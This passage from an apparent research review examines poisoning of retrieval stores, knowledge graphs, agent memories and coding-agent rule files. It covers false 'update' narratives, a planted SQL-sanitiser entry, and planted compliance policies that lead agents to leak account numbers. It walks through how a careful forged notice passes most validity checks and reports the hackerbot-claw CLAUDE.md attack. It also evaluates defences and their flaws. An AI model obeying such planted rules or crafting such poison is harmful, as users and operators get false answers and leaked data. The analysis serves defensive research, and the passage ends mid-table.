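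A further experiment in *One Shot Dominance* isolated the effect of cited authority. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. The researchers changed the right answer to a wrong one in genuine documents, then mixed these with unaltered documents. When three quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer only 2.5% of the time. With an authority's endorsement added to the false documents, it did so 46.1% of the time, even though most of the documents contradicted the false answer and the model probably already knew the true one. A compromised agency would not have to invent such an endorsement, because it could give its own.

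Other attacks explain why the false answer contradicts the true one. CorruptRAG, another single-document attack, labels the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as current. *ToxicRAG* uses a longer story, in which people used to accept the true answer, invented events made it obsolete, and named institutions now agree on the new one. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The false document says that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected a labelling error and several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

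A false update is hard for a contradiction check to catch because uncompromised stores also contain real updates, such as each year's new benefit rate. TRIS therefore exempts legitimate updates, and a false one might pass through this exemption. Munir and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG-style attacks, and *ToxicRAG* measures no defences, so neither paper shows how often that would happen.

*ToxicRAG* reports attack success rates without defences of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. The four models tested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest rate in each collection, but never by more than six points. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document per question, reached 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, even though one of its texts ranked first in 90% of searches, compared with 47% for *ToxicRAG*. This suggests that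 the content of a false document can matter more than its position in the search results, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the stores were tiny (115 to 127 honest passages for Natural Questions) and each figure comes from one run. A separate run in the same preprint, with the same model, retriever and default settings, gave 71% on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main run.

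TrustRAG did much better against CorruptRAG in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, holding both versions of the attack to 3% or 4% on Natural Questions. However, the retrieval scores imply that poisoned texts filled most of the five places for a typical question. TrustRAG therefore faced a group of similar texts, and the result does not show how it would handle a single poisoned text.

### A false entry in a graph of 42 million nodes

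An attacker has even less to disguise in a knowledge graph, because an agent retrieves entries by exact query and text doesn't have to compete for a high rank. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied a graph that software engineers use in production. It has about 42 million nodes for items such as functions and packages, and links that show relationships such as which function calls another. AI agents query it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

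In the main scenario, an agent must check whether a program is protected against SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary input. The researchers added three linked entries to the graph: a function that receives user requests, one that cleans the input, and one that passes it to the database. The cleaning function did not exist in the code. Before the change, the agent said it could not confirm that the program cleaned its input. Afterwards, it reasoned soundly from the invented links and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

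The researchers then ran this scenario 30 times with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave each model a tool for querying the graph, asked it directly whether SQL injection was mitigated, and told it to answer yes or no with a brief justification. For experimental control, the tool returned the same false entries whatever the query. One of the 270 trials timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false security claim.

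The count depends partly on the scoring. Two people classified each response as trusting, sceptical or mixed. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 responses were first classified as mixed, but the researchers moved them to the trusting group because the responses accepted the claim with only minor caveats. If those six are counted as mixed, that model's rate of trusting responses is 80%, and the other eight models stay at 100%. Repeating the test with a live database instead of fixed answers gave the same pattern. In another scenario, a false entry advertised a newer version of a software package, and the models accepted it in all 270 trials.

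The wording of the question made a much larger difference. When the researchers asked three of the models for an open-ended analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged, so the lower figures don't measure how often they detected the false entry. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider the direct question more typical of how people use such agents. Someone who asks a benefits assistant for this month's rate also wants a direct answer.

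One model, GPT-5.1, never accepted the claim when the researchers pasted the entries into the prompt as text, but always accepted it when the same data came through a tool. A safety test that uses only pasted text could therefore make a vulnerable agent look resistant.

Careless false entries were accepted less often. No model accepted entries with names that openly suggested hacking, and three models accepted those with smaller flaws, such as the wrong file extension, 15% to 32% of the time. Once the names followed the graph's conventions, acceptance rose to 100%. When false entries presented insecure programming patterns as established practice, three models accepted them in only 0% to 20% of ten trials each. They identified the patterns as bad practice regardless of what the graph contained. This resistance is useful for code but would not help with a benefit rate, because $993 looks no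 more dangerous than $943.

In the variant closest to a compromised publisher, the researchers changed the properties of an existing function, without adding anything to the graph, so that its entry described it as safe and reviewed by the security team. Three models accepted this in every valid trial. The researchers then showed them snapshots of the entry from before and after the change. GPT-5-mini still accepted the claim in 28 of 29 valid trials (96.6%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 30. All three models treated the change as an ordinary repair.

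This last result is not entirely the models' fault, since a real repair could have produced the same two snapshots. The better answer would have been to ask for the source code. The study did not compare the models with people, and a human analyst who saw only the graph might also have believed it.

### Defences for the graph

The simplest protection Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested was to make the agents' connection to the graph read-only. In the system they studied, any logged-in user could write to the graph through that connection. Removing this permission blocks that direct route whichever model is in use, but it does not block false data that arrives through the normal import process, which a compromised publisher would use.

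Warnings in the instructions had no measurable effect. The researchers told the models to verify all tool responses independently and to treat outside data as potentially compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. They had only one tool, so they had little to verify the data against.

A "devil's advocate" prompt asks the model to reconsider after its first answer. The blind version asked in general terms whether any of the data might be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then raised concerns about the false data in 100% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. Each model raised concerns about honest data exactly as often, so its concerns did not help distinguish false data from honest data.

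In another version, the prompt named the invented function and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it. When the data came through a tool, the three models now caught the false entry in 96.7% to 100% of trials. These rates overstate how useful this prompt would be, because an operator seldom knows which entry to suspect and the study doesn't report how often the same question raises false alarms about honest entries. The researchers also caution that the tool's identical response to every query may have made some models suspicious.

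History helped agents detect new entries. When the cleaning function was missing from an earlier snapshot, agents flagged it as a recent and suspicious addition. But a publisher that adds honest pages every day would raise the same suspicion, and history did not help agents detect the changed properties.

The most promising defence against a publisher problem was a second tool that searched the source code, which showed that the cleaning function did not exist. In ten trials per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer accepted the graph's claim, while GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid trials (25%). Most often, the models pointed out the discrepancy and recommended investigating it. An attacker could try to plant a matching file in the source code, but that would require access to a second system with its own review process.

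These trials were few, and the second tool gave a clear answer. Weaker outside evidence did not have the same effect in a related experiment, where the agent could also search records of programming work that didn't mention the cleaning function. The agent said that not all code changes appear in such records, and it kept its conclusion. A second source seems to help mainly when it contradicts the false claim outright.

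Newer models may behave differently from the nine in this study, but not necessarily better. In a small side test with pasted text, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 each rejected the false claim in all five trials, while the later Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in all five. Five trials are too few to establish a trend. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend retesting with real tools after every model upgrade.

### Short posts on the open web

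Outside the laboratory, people already try to influence AI answers with ordinary posts. Koebler reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) that peptide companies had flooded a Reddit forum for "biohackers" with posts for this purpose.

A Cornell Tech study measured how little text it can take to mislead deep-research agents, which search the web, read many pages and write a report with citations. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) summarizes the results, which apparently come from the preprint *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). In the open-source agents the researchers examined, 16.7% to 23.4% of the retrieved addresses led to user-written content, most often on Reddit. The same popular thread can turn up for many related questions, so one false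 comment may affect the answers to all of them.

The researchers used software to alter pages after an agent had retrieved them, and posted nothing on live sites. Adding about 13 words was enough to get an invented product into 38% to 51% of responses when the agent had retrieved the altered text. Spreading the message over several sources raised this to as much as 62%. In one test, an agent recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin and cited the altered page as its source.

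These percentages don't account for the difficulty of getting a real post retrieved. The researchers ran the full attack only on three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, according to Begeek's *Une simple phrase sur Reddit peut faire dérailler une recherche avec l'IA*. For commercial products, they measured only how often the products cite user posts. About 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to such posts, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's.

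The Cornell researchers also tried blocking community sites, filtering sources before use and scanning the finished answer. Begeek reports that none of these methods worked well without making the answers worse. Detectors of machine-written text failed because the added text was sometimes more fluent than the genuine comments around it.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes a live experiment in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. One likely explanation is that there were no honest pages about the made-up concept to compete with the posts.

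The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supports that explanation. When they added many more correct texts to the Natural Questions store, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 3%, and the stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 20%. Extra correct texts can protect a store only if the attacker does not control them, so a benefit rate with a single official source is closer to the made-up concept.

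## How false rules gain authority over an agent

A norm is valid because an authority adopted it, so a false norm may never conflict with anything outside the AI system's stored knowledge. For example, if an AI agent reads in an agency's handbook that it must suspend payments after one missed appointment, nobody can find out whether that is the rule by watching appointments or payments.

### Why observation doesn't settle it

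A rule can remain valid even when people break it, as a speed limit does on a road where most drivers ignore it. Common practice is still some evidence of what the rule is, but following a false rule can create that evidence. Once the agent has spent a few months suspending payments after a single missed appointment, the agency's case files will show this as consistent practice. A false figure seldom creates its own evidence, because telling people that the monthly rate is $993 doesn't change the amount they receive.

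A contradiction between rules is also weaker evidence that one is false than a contradiction between facts. Two different rates for the same month can't both be right, but two conflicting rules can both be genuine, because a later rule normally replaces an earlier one of the same rank and a specific rule can make an exception to a general one. An attacker can therefore present a false rule as an amendment, much as they can present a false fact as an update.

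An agent that obeys a false rule behaves much as its operator wants. It looks up the policy, cites it and follows it, so it would do well on a test of groundedness.

### Five tests for a rule

Adopting a rule usually leaves traces that an operator can check to see who issued the rule, by what procedure, which cases it covers, when it takes effect and whether it fits with higher-ranking rules.

Suppose an agency's website carries Notice 12, which orders staff to suspend payments after one missed appointment instead of two. A ministry order gives the agency's deputy director the power to change appointment rules, but only for new claims. The deputy director must put each change before a claimants' panel, which keeps its own minutes, and wait 28 days before the change takes effect. A statute also requires a written warning before any suspension. The table compares a genuine notice with two false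 ones that someone with a stolen login might publish.

| Test | Careless false notice | Careful false notice | Genuine notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Fails: names the head of IT | Passes: names the deputy director | Passes |
| Procedure | Fails: no entry in the panel's minutes | Fails: no entry in the panel's minutes | Passes |
| Scope | Fails: covers all claims | Passes: covers new claims only | Passes |
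| Date | Fails: takes effect the next day | Passes: takes effect after 28 days | Passes |
| Higher-ranking rules | Fails: no written warning | Passes: keeps the written warning | Passes |

The careful attacker passes four tests by reading the ministry's order and the statute and writing a notice that complies with both. Only the minutes expose the false notice, because the panel keeps them outside the agency's systems. If the agency kept them, the attacker could add an entry. The issuer test is weak in this form because anyone can type the deputy director's name. Calling the deputy director would strengthen it, and requiring a digital signature might too, unless the attacker can also sign.

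A notice can also be invalid when nobody has attacked the agency. For example, Notice 12 would be invalid if the deputy director forgot to consult the panel.

### One planted rule among sixty

The defence in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* relies on how a rule is worded and uses none of these five tests. The study simulates drones, ground vehicles and a robot that guard five gates. The knowledge store contains 60 genuine rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the units' capabilities. For each command, the retriever gives the language model the three most similar rules.

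The simulated attacker can add rules but can't change existing ones. The planted rules require all units to go to a single gate, but a genuine rule requires at least one unit at every gate at all times. When the command was to secure all the gates, the retriever ranked a planted rule first and the genuine rule second, so the model received two contradictory rules.

A single planted rule reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands. When the store held five planted rules, they filled an average of 2.65 of the three places. The researchers counted a command as corrupted whenever a planted rule reached the model, so these figures don't measure how often the units would have left their gates.

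Their defence has two detectors. One learns a boundary around the embeddings of the 60 genuine rules and flags anything outside it. The other uses the three categories. It measures the distance d(r, c) from a rule r to the most similar rule in each category c, and then calculates

spread(r) = largest d(r, c) − smallest d(r, c)

A genuine rule is close to its own category and far from at least one other, so its spread is high. The planted rules mixed vocabulary from all three categories, so their spread was low. Every genuine rule had a spread above 0.20 and every planted rule had one below 0.15, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.17. Together, the two detectors caught all 24 planted rules and flagged none of the 60 genuine ones.

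This perfect score is probably weak evidence of how the system would handle new rules. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the gap and counted false alarms only on the rules they had used to set up the detectors. As printed, the formula also compares each genuine rule with a list that includes the rule itself, so its smallest distance is zero. A genuine new rule would not be on that list and might score lower. The system permanently deletes any rule it flags, so a false alarm could remove a genuine one.

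A compromised publisher could also reword an existing rule in its usual style. The paper's introduction gives a hypothetical example in which an order to engage only confirmed hostile vehicles is changed to an order to engage any approaching vehicle. The changed order would still read like a rule of engagement. The experiments did not include this kind of change, and the researchers list attacks confined to one category and attacks adapted to the defence as future work.

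### Policies that agents cite as their authority

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed planted policies through many sessions of simulated office work. One agent retrieves governance policies, another summarizes the obligations in them, and a third writes a report for executives. All three share a store of 90 genuine background documents, and the system saves their outputs there after each session. The attacker needs only permission to upload a document.

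Each planted document resembles an ordinary compliance policy, but it leads agents to put a customer, account, patient or medical record number in their reports. Ahad and colleagues treat this as a breach of data protection rules. They call the effect semantic norm drift because the agents come to treat the planted policy as their norm.

They tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, and compared the agents' outputs with and without each one. Five had no effect because the main test model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, included the prohibited number even without them. The other 65 raised the share of that model's outputs with a prohibited number by an average of 69 percentage points. For four other open models, the average increases ranged from 51 to 64 points.

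For 59 of the 65 documents, gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document in its written reasoning as its authority for including the number. For the other six, it complied without mentioning the planted document.

The harm also appeared quickly. In longer runs with 14 of the most effective documents and four models, the share of outputs free of prohibited numbers fell to 19% of its starting value within five sessions and was still at that level after 20. Without a planted document, the share rose slightly.

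The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. A text search found prohibited numbers in only 19% of outputs, and adding the verdicts of a language model judge raised this to 88%. The researchers explain that some outputs convey the identifier without naming it. Such an output might leak the number under another label, or it might only discuss the need to include it.

Four safety classifiers, models trained to flag harmful text, checked the documents at upload and at each retrieval, then checked the final reports. ServiceNow trained one of them, AprielGuard, to recognize memory poisoning. AprielGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged nothing for any of the 70 documents.

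The abstract extends this result to all four classifiers, but the paper's tables contradict that. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents at upload. The paper reports that 54 documents passed all four classifiers at every point and changed the agents' behaviour. But WildGuard's 30% is 21 of 70, so at most 49 could have passed. The paper also gives the number of AprielGuard checks as both 508 and 510, because it counts either 168 or 170 in the longer runs. That difference is trivial, but the other discrepancies affect the estimate of how much of the attack a company could have noticed.

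To test the effect of official wording, the researchers rewrote five documents as blunt orders. WildGuard blocked four of the five at upload, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked only one each. The official wording therefore explains only part of why those two classifiers missed the planted policies.

A-MemGuard, a defence for agents' memories, blocked a larger share of genuine regulatory documents (8 of 10) than of planted ones (7 of 14).

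The researchers created the planted documents, using gpt-oss-20b, which was also their main test model, to draft many of them. Three people rated the drafts for plausibility and for signs of harmful intent. The printed scale for harmful intent runs from 1 (highly concerning) to 5 (no concern), yet the researchers kept drafts that scored 2.5 or less, which would be the worrying ones. This is probably a slip in the description, but it weakens the claim that people can't tell the documents from genuine policies. The five tested models are also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would behave.

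### Blaming the model

A company that finds account numbers in its reports may conclude that the model is faulty and retrain it, but if a planted policy is the cause, retraining won't remove that policy. Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap. They tested it on 64 confirmed cases with three methods from *Who&When*, an earlier study of failures among cooperating agents.

The paper's headline figure of 64 out of 64 comes from the worst of its three methods, which attributed the fault to the model in every case. Another method attributed the fault to the memory in 32 cases and to the model in the other 32. The third classed the memory's role as ambiguous every time.

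The paper compares these results with an accuracy of 53.5% on ordinary failures. The comparison is loose because the task in *Who&When* was to identify which agent caused a failure and at what point, not whether the fault was in the memory or the model.

The paper also offers a proof that no audit of the model can show whether a planted policy or the model's training caused the leak. The proof starts with the logs of a system that contains a planted policy. It then replaces the policy with harmless filler and assumes a model trained to leak numbers at the same rate. The outputs and the classifiers' verdicts match those of the poisoned system, much as two stores can match word for word when only one is true.

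However, the logs in the proof also include the retrieved text, which differs between the planted policy and the filler. An auditor could also run the model with an empty memory, in which case the badly trained model would still leak numbers and the sound one should stop. The proof therefore applies to an auditor who sees only the normal system's outputs and verdicts, and does not support the paper's broader claim that deliberately testing the model would fail too.

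### Removing, watching and labelling

The most direct of the study's three remedies is to remove documents one at a time and see whether the violation disappears. The system first runs three times with its full memory, and at least two of the runs must show the violation. The document that agents retrieve most often is then removed, and the system runs three more times. If the violation disappears in most of these runs, that document is identified as the cause. Otherwise, it is put back and the next one is removed. A store of 91 documents could require up to 276 runs, although a planted policy that agents retrieve often should be tested early.

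The researchers tested the method in 25 attack scenarios, one of which did not reliably reproduce the violation. The method found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 (87.5%). In the three failures, gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, because health records vocabulary in the store had led it to do so.

There were no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, which is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 19%. The result also comes from the sixth version of the experiment, the first to meet all the researchers' targets. Two earlier versions produced one false alarm each.

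Removal testing has a more basic limit with false rules, because it starts from a confirmed violation and someone must already know that account numbers don't belong in the reports. It also identifies whichever document causes a behaviour, even if that document is a genuine policy. It could miss two planted documents that support each other, since removing either one would leave the other in force.

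Another remedy is to look for documents that agents retrieve unusually widely, because a planted policy has to reach several agents to do its full damage, while an ordinary one should come up for only one agent's kind of query. The study scores each document by comparing the three agents' queries in pairs. If both queries in a pair retrieve the document, the pair's value is the cosine distance between them, which measures how different they are on a scale from 0 to 2. Otherwise, the value is zero. The document's score is the average of the three values.

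All 18 planted documents scored at least 1.48 and all 8 harmless ones scored zero, so the score separated them perfectly. But the average cosine distance among three queries can't exceed 1.5, and the paper reports 1.544 for the financial documents, so its software must calculate something other than the score it defines. Eight harmless documents are also too few to represent a company's policies. A genuine data protection policy, for example, applies to everyone's work and might well come up for all three agents.

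Ahad and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid this check without weakening the attack. They altered planted documents in 25 ways. Eleven of the altered documents fell below the threshold, and all eleven lost their effect. They call this result a theorem but support it with these trials instead of a proof. They also concede that an attacker could plant several narrow documents, one for each agent.

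The last remedy attaches an integrity label to each document from outside the organization, and the store keeps that label permanently. Whenever an agent retrieves a labelled document, a filter deletes any instruction to include a particular field or identifier. An earlier defence, FIDES, also labels outside content, but its labels last only until the session ends.

In the second session, the permanent labels stopped the attack in 107 of 110 combinations of document and model. FIDES stopped it in 9, and in those the attack had no effect anyway. In a separate set of 55 demonstrations, the labels always survived, and the filter stopped all 24 financial attacks. With health records, it stopped 13 of 15 attacks on two of the models, but only one of eight on Mistral-7B and none of eight on gpt-oss-20b. The paper attributes these failures to the same health records vocabulary but doesn't reconcile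 them with the earlier 107 of 110.

Whether the filter stops a compromised publisher depends largely on whether the system labels that publisher internal or external. The filter would leave a false policy from the company's own compliance office unchanged because it counts as internal. It would remove the key phrase from a genuine circular in which an outside regulator requires a new field. An agent can also summarize an outside document, and the system would then store the summary as internal.

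### Learning a project's norms from its code

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic way to check rules. Its system, RepoNorm, finds a software project's norms by reading the project's repository of code, documents and change history. Coding agents can easily miss these norms. In one test, an agent's change to the Jinja template library passed all 171 functional checks but omitted the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires.

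RepoNorm records each norm as a rule with a scope, a condition and any exception, along with the evidence for the rule. It should turn the sentence "For new tests, use pytest" into a rule that applies when someone adds tests. A rule that covered all existing tests would go beyond the evidence, even if it quoted the sentence correctly.

RepoNorm also infers unwritten norms from code. It found that some Jinja functions return a configured "undefined" value when given an empty list, and it proposed this as a norm for all functions that reduce a list to one value. Then it searched for counterexamples. The function that adds up a list returns its starting value, normally zero, so RepoNorm narrowed the norm to functions that select an item from the list.

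When a question remains open, RepoNorm searches the change history. An old change may show that developers deliberately kept a behaviour or retired a rule. RepoNorm can't accept or reject a norm based on history alone.

With RepoNorm's guidance, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with an average of 72.6% of the applicable norms over 121 tasks, up from 65.6%. Its compliance with contribution requirements, such as tests and changelogs, rose from 33.8% to 49.2%. Of 300 sampled norms that the system had accepted, 258 (86%) were correct in every field, but the accepted norms fully captured only 35 of the 160 reference norms (22%).

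RepoNorm checks scope carefully and sometimes checks dates. It also grades each norm as required, recommended or merely observed, but it bases the grade on the wording or on practice in the code and does not check who had the power to adopt the rule. He and colleagues did not test the system against an adversary. All its evidence comes from the repository it examines, so someone who slipped a false requirement into the contribution guide would also be supplying RepoNorm's evidence for it. If developers and agents then followed the requirement, the code would become evidence for it too.

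False rules can arise without a false document. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that observes harmful behaviour, writes a security policy against it and stores the policy. The attacker causes a real harmful episode from which the defence derives a faulty policy. This policy blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of availability. A check of the issuer would find nothing wrong, because the defence wrote the policy through its normal process.

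### Rules for coding agents

Many coding agents start by reading a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the security company Tenable, the model treats these configuration files as authoritative, and they tend to pass through code reviews that focus on business logic. A false rule in one of these files can therefore influence every later session.

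LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* tested whether outside documentation could add a false rule to a project's standards. The test used Context Hub, an open-source service that supplies coding agents with documentation from community contributors. In March 2026, LAP's developer, Mickey Shmueli, prepared two false guides to payment and banking services and delivered them to agents through a local copy of Context Hub, without uploading anything to the live service. Each guide required a software package that did not exist and asked the agent to record it as a project standard. One guide cited compliance with the security standard for card payments as the reason.

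Shmueli ran 240 isolated trials with three Claude models. The table combines the results for the two guides.

| Model | Added the invented package to the project | Added the false rule to CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

In 15 trials, Opus wrote the rule that required the package, though it never added the package itself. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package and added it in the same trial. The agents had orders to consult the service and follow the setup steps in its documents, which favoured the attack. Shmueli also develops a competitor to Context Hub, but he describes his method in detail and used a simple text-matching script to produce the counts.

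The agents could have exposed these false rules by searching the public package index, because the package named in the rules did not exist. That search would no longer help if the attacker registered a package under that name, and many false rules contain no fact that an agent could check.

Context7, a similar documentation service, let the maintainers of software libraries add "Custom Rules" for AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reported that researchers at Noma Labs had found a way to send malicious instructions through this feature. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* lists the flaw for versions up to 2.1.2. Context7's operator, Upstash, published a fix on 23 February 2026, according to LAP. PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reported no confirmed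 attacks at the time of disclosure. The feature gave each maintainer a trusted channel for rules, as a compromised publisher would have.

A real attack on an instruction file followed within days. Datadog, one of the targets, reported that an account called hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. The account described itself as an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the reported attacks did not involve rules. In one case, StepSecurity found that the account had stolen an access token through an automated check that ran code from strangers' pull requests.

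In the repository ambient-code/platform, however, the account rewrote CLAUDE.md to make Claude Code commit harmful changes. VPNCentral's *Hackerbot-Claw Bot Attacks*, which summarizes StepSecurity's findings, reports that Claude recognized the attempt as a supply-chain attack. The attacker was an outsider to the project, which gave a reviewer some reason for suspicion. If one of the project's own maintainers had committed a more carefully worded rule, Claude would have had much less reason to suspect it.

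## Comparing sources that may not be independent

A compromised publisher controls its own pages but usually not everyone else's, so an operator can check whether other sources give the same figure or rule. In multi-source attestation, the operator accepts a claim only when several independent sources confirm it, but it is hard to find out which sources are independent.

### Counting origins instead of pages

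The operator's software collects every report it can find on a question. It groups the reports that come from the same origin, weights each origin by its reliability, and adds up the weights behind each answer. If too few origins remain, or no answer has enough support, the software abstains and passes the question to a person.

Suppose an operator wants to know how much the benefits agency actually pays each month. The agency's page, an advice site and a newspaper give $993, while a bank and a charity give $943. If the software counts pages, $993 wins by three to two. But the advice site copied the agency's page and the newspaper used the agency's press release, so these three reports have a single origin. The bank looked at deposits in its customers' accounts, and the charity asked claimants what they had received. If the software counts origins and weights them equally, $943 wins by two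 to one. If the charity had taken its figure from the bank, each figure would have one origin and the software should abstain.

### How many sources can be compromised

Let n be the number of origins and f the largest number that the operator thinks could be compromised. If f + 1 origins give the same answer, at least one of them is honest. The honest origins can always reach that number by themselves if n − f is at least f + 1, which means

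n ≥ 2f + 1

The rule therefore works only if fewer than half of the origins are compromised. Three origins can tolerate one compromised member, and five can tolerate two. This assumes that every honest origin answers, and answers correctly. If up to f honest origins might stay silent, the operator may have to decide with only n − f reports, f of which could be false. At least f + 1 honest reports are then guaranteed only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

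The same number appears in the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. Several participants must reach the same decision by exchanging messages, but a faulty participant can tell the others different things. Suppose a publisher sends a rate to two assistants, which compare notes before they act. Assistant A received $943, but assistant B reports that it received $993. A can't tell whether the publisher sent two different rates or B is lying. With unsigned messages, no procedure solves this for three participants if one may be faulty, and in general agreement among n participants, of which up to f may be faulty, requires n ≥ 3f + 1. Agreement means only that the honest participants act alike, so if the publisher is faulty, they may all settle on the wrong rate.

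An operator that collects all the reports in one place doesn't have this problem, so the majority condition is enough. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, also require fewer than half of the sources to be compromised, but they justify this by assuming that the attackers act independently. In either problem, f has to include every source that a single break-in could compromise.

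### Answering from separate groups of passages

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so one false passage can influence how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that applies voting to retrieved passages. RobustRAG splits the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. In most of the paper's tests, each of ten passages forms its own group.

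Combining the answers is easy for multiple-choice questions, where the most common choice wins. Suppose nine genuine passages give seven votes for the right answer and two for another. Adding one false passage can raise the other answer to three votes at most, so the right answer still wins.

Free text needs another method, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. The keyword version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers or three of them, whichever is fewer. A word found only in one false passage is therefore dropped when there are ten answers, but it is kept if the other passages had nothing relevant and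 only five answers remain.

Another version combines the answers while the model writes. For each next word or part of a word, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns given each group. No probability can exceed 1, so a false passage can change each total by at most 1.

These limits make it possible to certify an answer. Xiang and colleagues work out every response the system could give if an attacker wrote anything in a fixed number of passages, then take the worst. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, Mistral-7B with the keyword version answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, the certificate guarantees a correct answer whatever an attacker writes in one of the ten passages. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Against the attacks the researchers ran, RobustRAG kept the attack success rate to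 15% or less, compared with up to 100% without it.

The certificate evaluates the defence but can't warn an operator about a particular answer. Calculating it requires honest passages and the correct answer, which a running system doesn't have. It also counts passages rather than publishers. Xiang and colleagues had web search in mind, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. Certified accuracy falls as the number of false passages rises, reaching zero when five of the ten are false.

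A compromised publisher can easily exceed that number. If the agency wrote six of the ten retrieved passages and all six give the false figure of $993, that figure wins a vote six to four. The keyword version would keep both figures and pass them to the model in alphabetical order, without their counts. An operator could put all of a publisher's passages in the same group, so that each publisher gets one vote and the certificate counts publishers. That would help when several publishers answer a question separately, but an assistant that reads only one agency's pages would have only one group.

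### Newer ways to find the majority

Later defences keep more of the original text than just keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages. In the paper's example, passages 1, 2 and 3 are compatible, and so are 1, 2 and 5, so the system keeps 1, 2 and 3.

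This method removes all the false passages if they are fewer than half and the detector finds contradictions perfectly. When the detector is imperfect, the proof requires that at most a fifth of the passages be false, and it limits how often the detector may err. One of these limits becomes stricter as passages are added, because the detector could wrongly report a contradiction with each extra honest passage. The detector that Shen and colleagues use scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

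In the main ReliabilityRAG experiment, one of ten passages contained a hidden instruction to give a false answer. When that passage ranked first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.6% to 31.2% without a defence. Accuracy was 59.6% with ReliabilityRAG and 57.6% with RobustRAG. When the passage ranked last, accuracy was 65.4% with ReliabilityRAG and 59.4% with RobustRAG.

Favoring high-ranked passages makes sense against outsiders, who struggle to reach the top of a search, but a compromised official page may already be there. In the version for 50 passages, the system draws small samples and is about 175 times as likely to pick the top passage as the last in any single draw. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy stayed at 72% when the attack was in the last passage but fell to 54% when it was in the first.

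*RAGSentinel*, an August 2026 preprint by Quan, Gao and colleagues, looks for unusual passages without comparing their answers. A separate model reads the question alone and then the question with each passage. The system records how much each passage changes the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while reading, and subtracts the average change. It then finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages, which a minority of passages can't move very far. The system removes passages far from this point or from their nearest neighbours, and sends at most half of the retrieved passages to the model that answers.

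The table shows results for Mistral-7B when one of ten passages came from PoisonedRAG. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of correct answers.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
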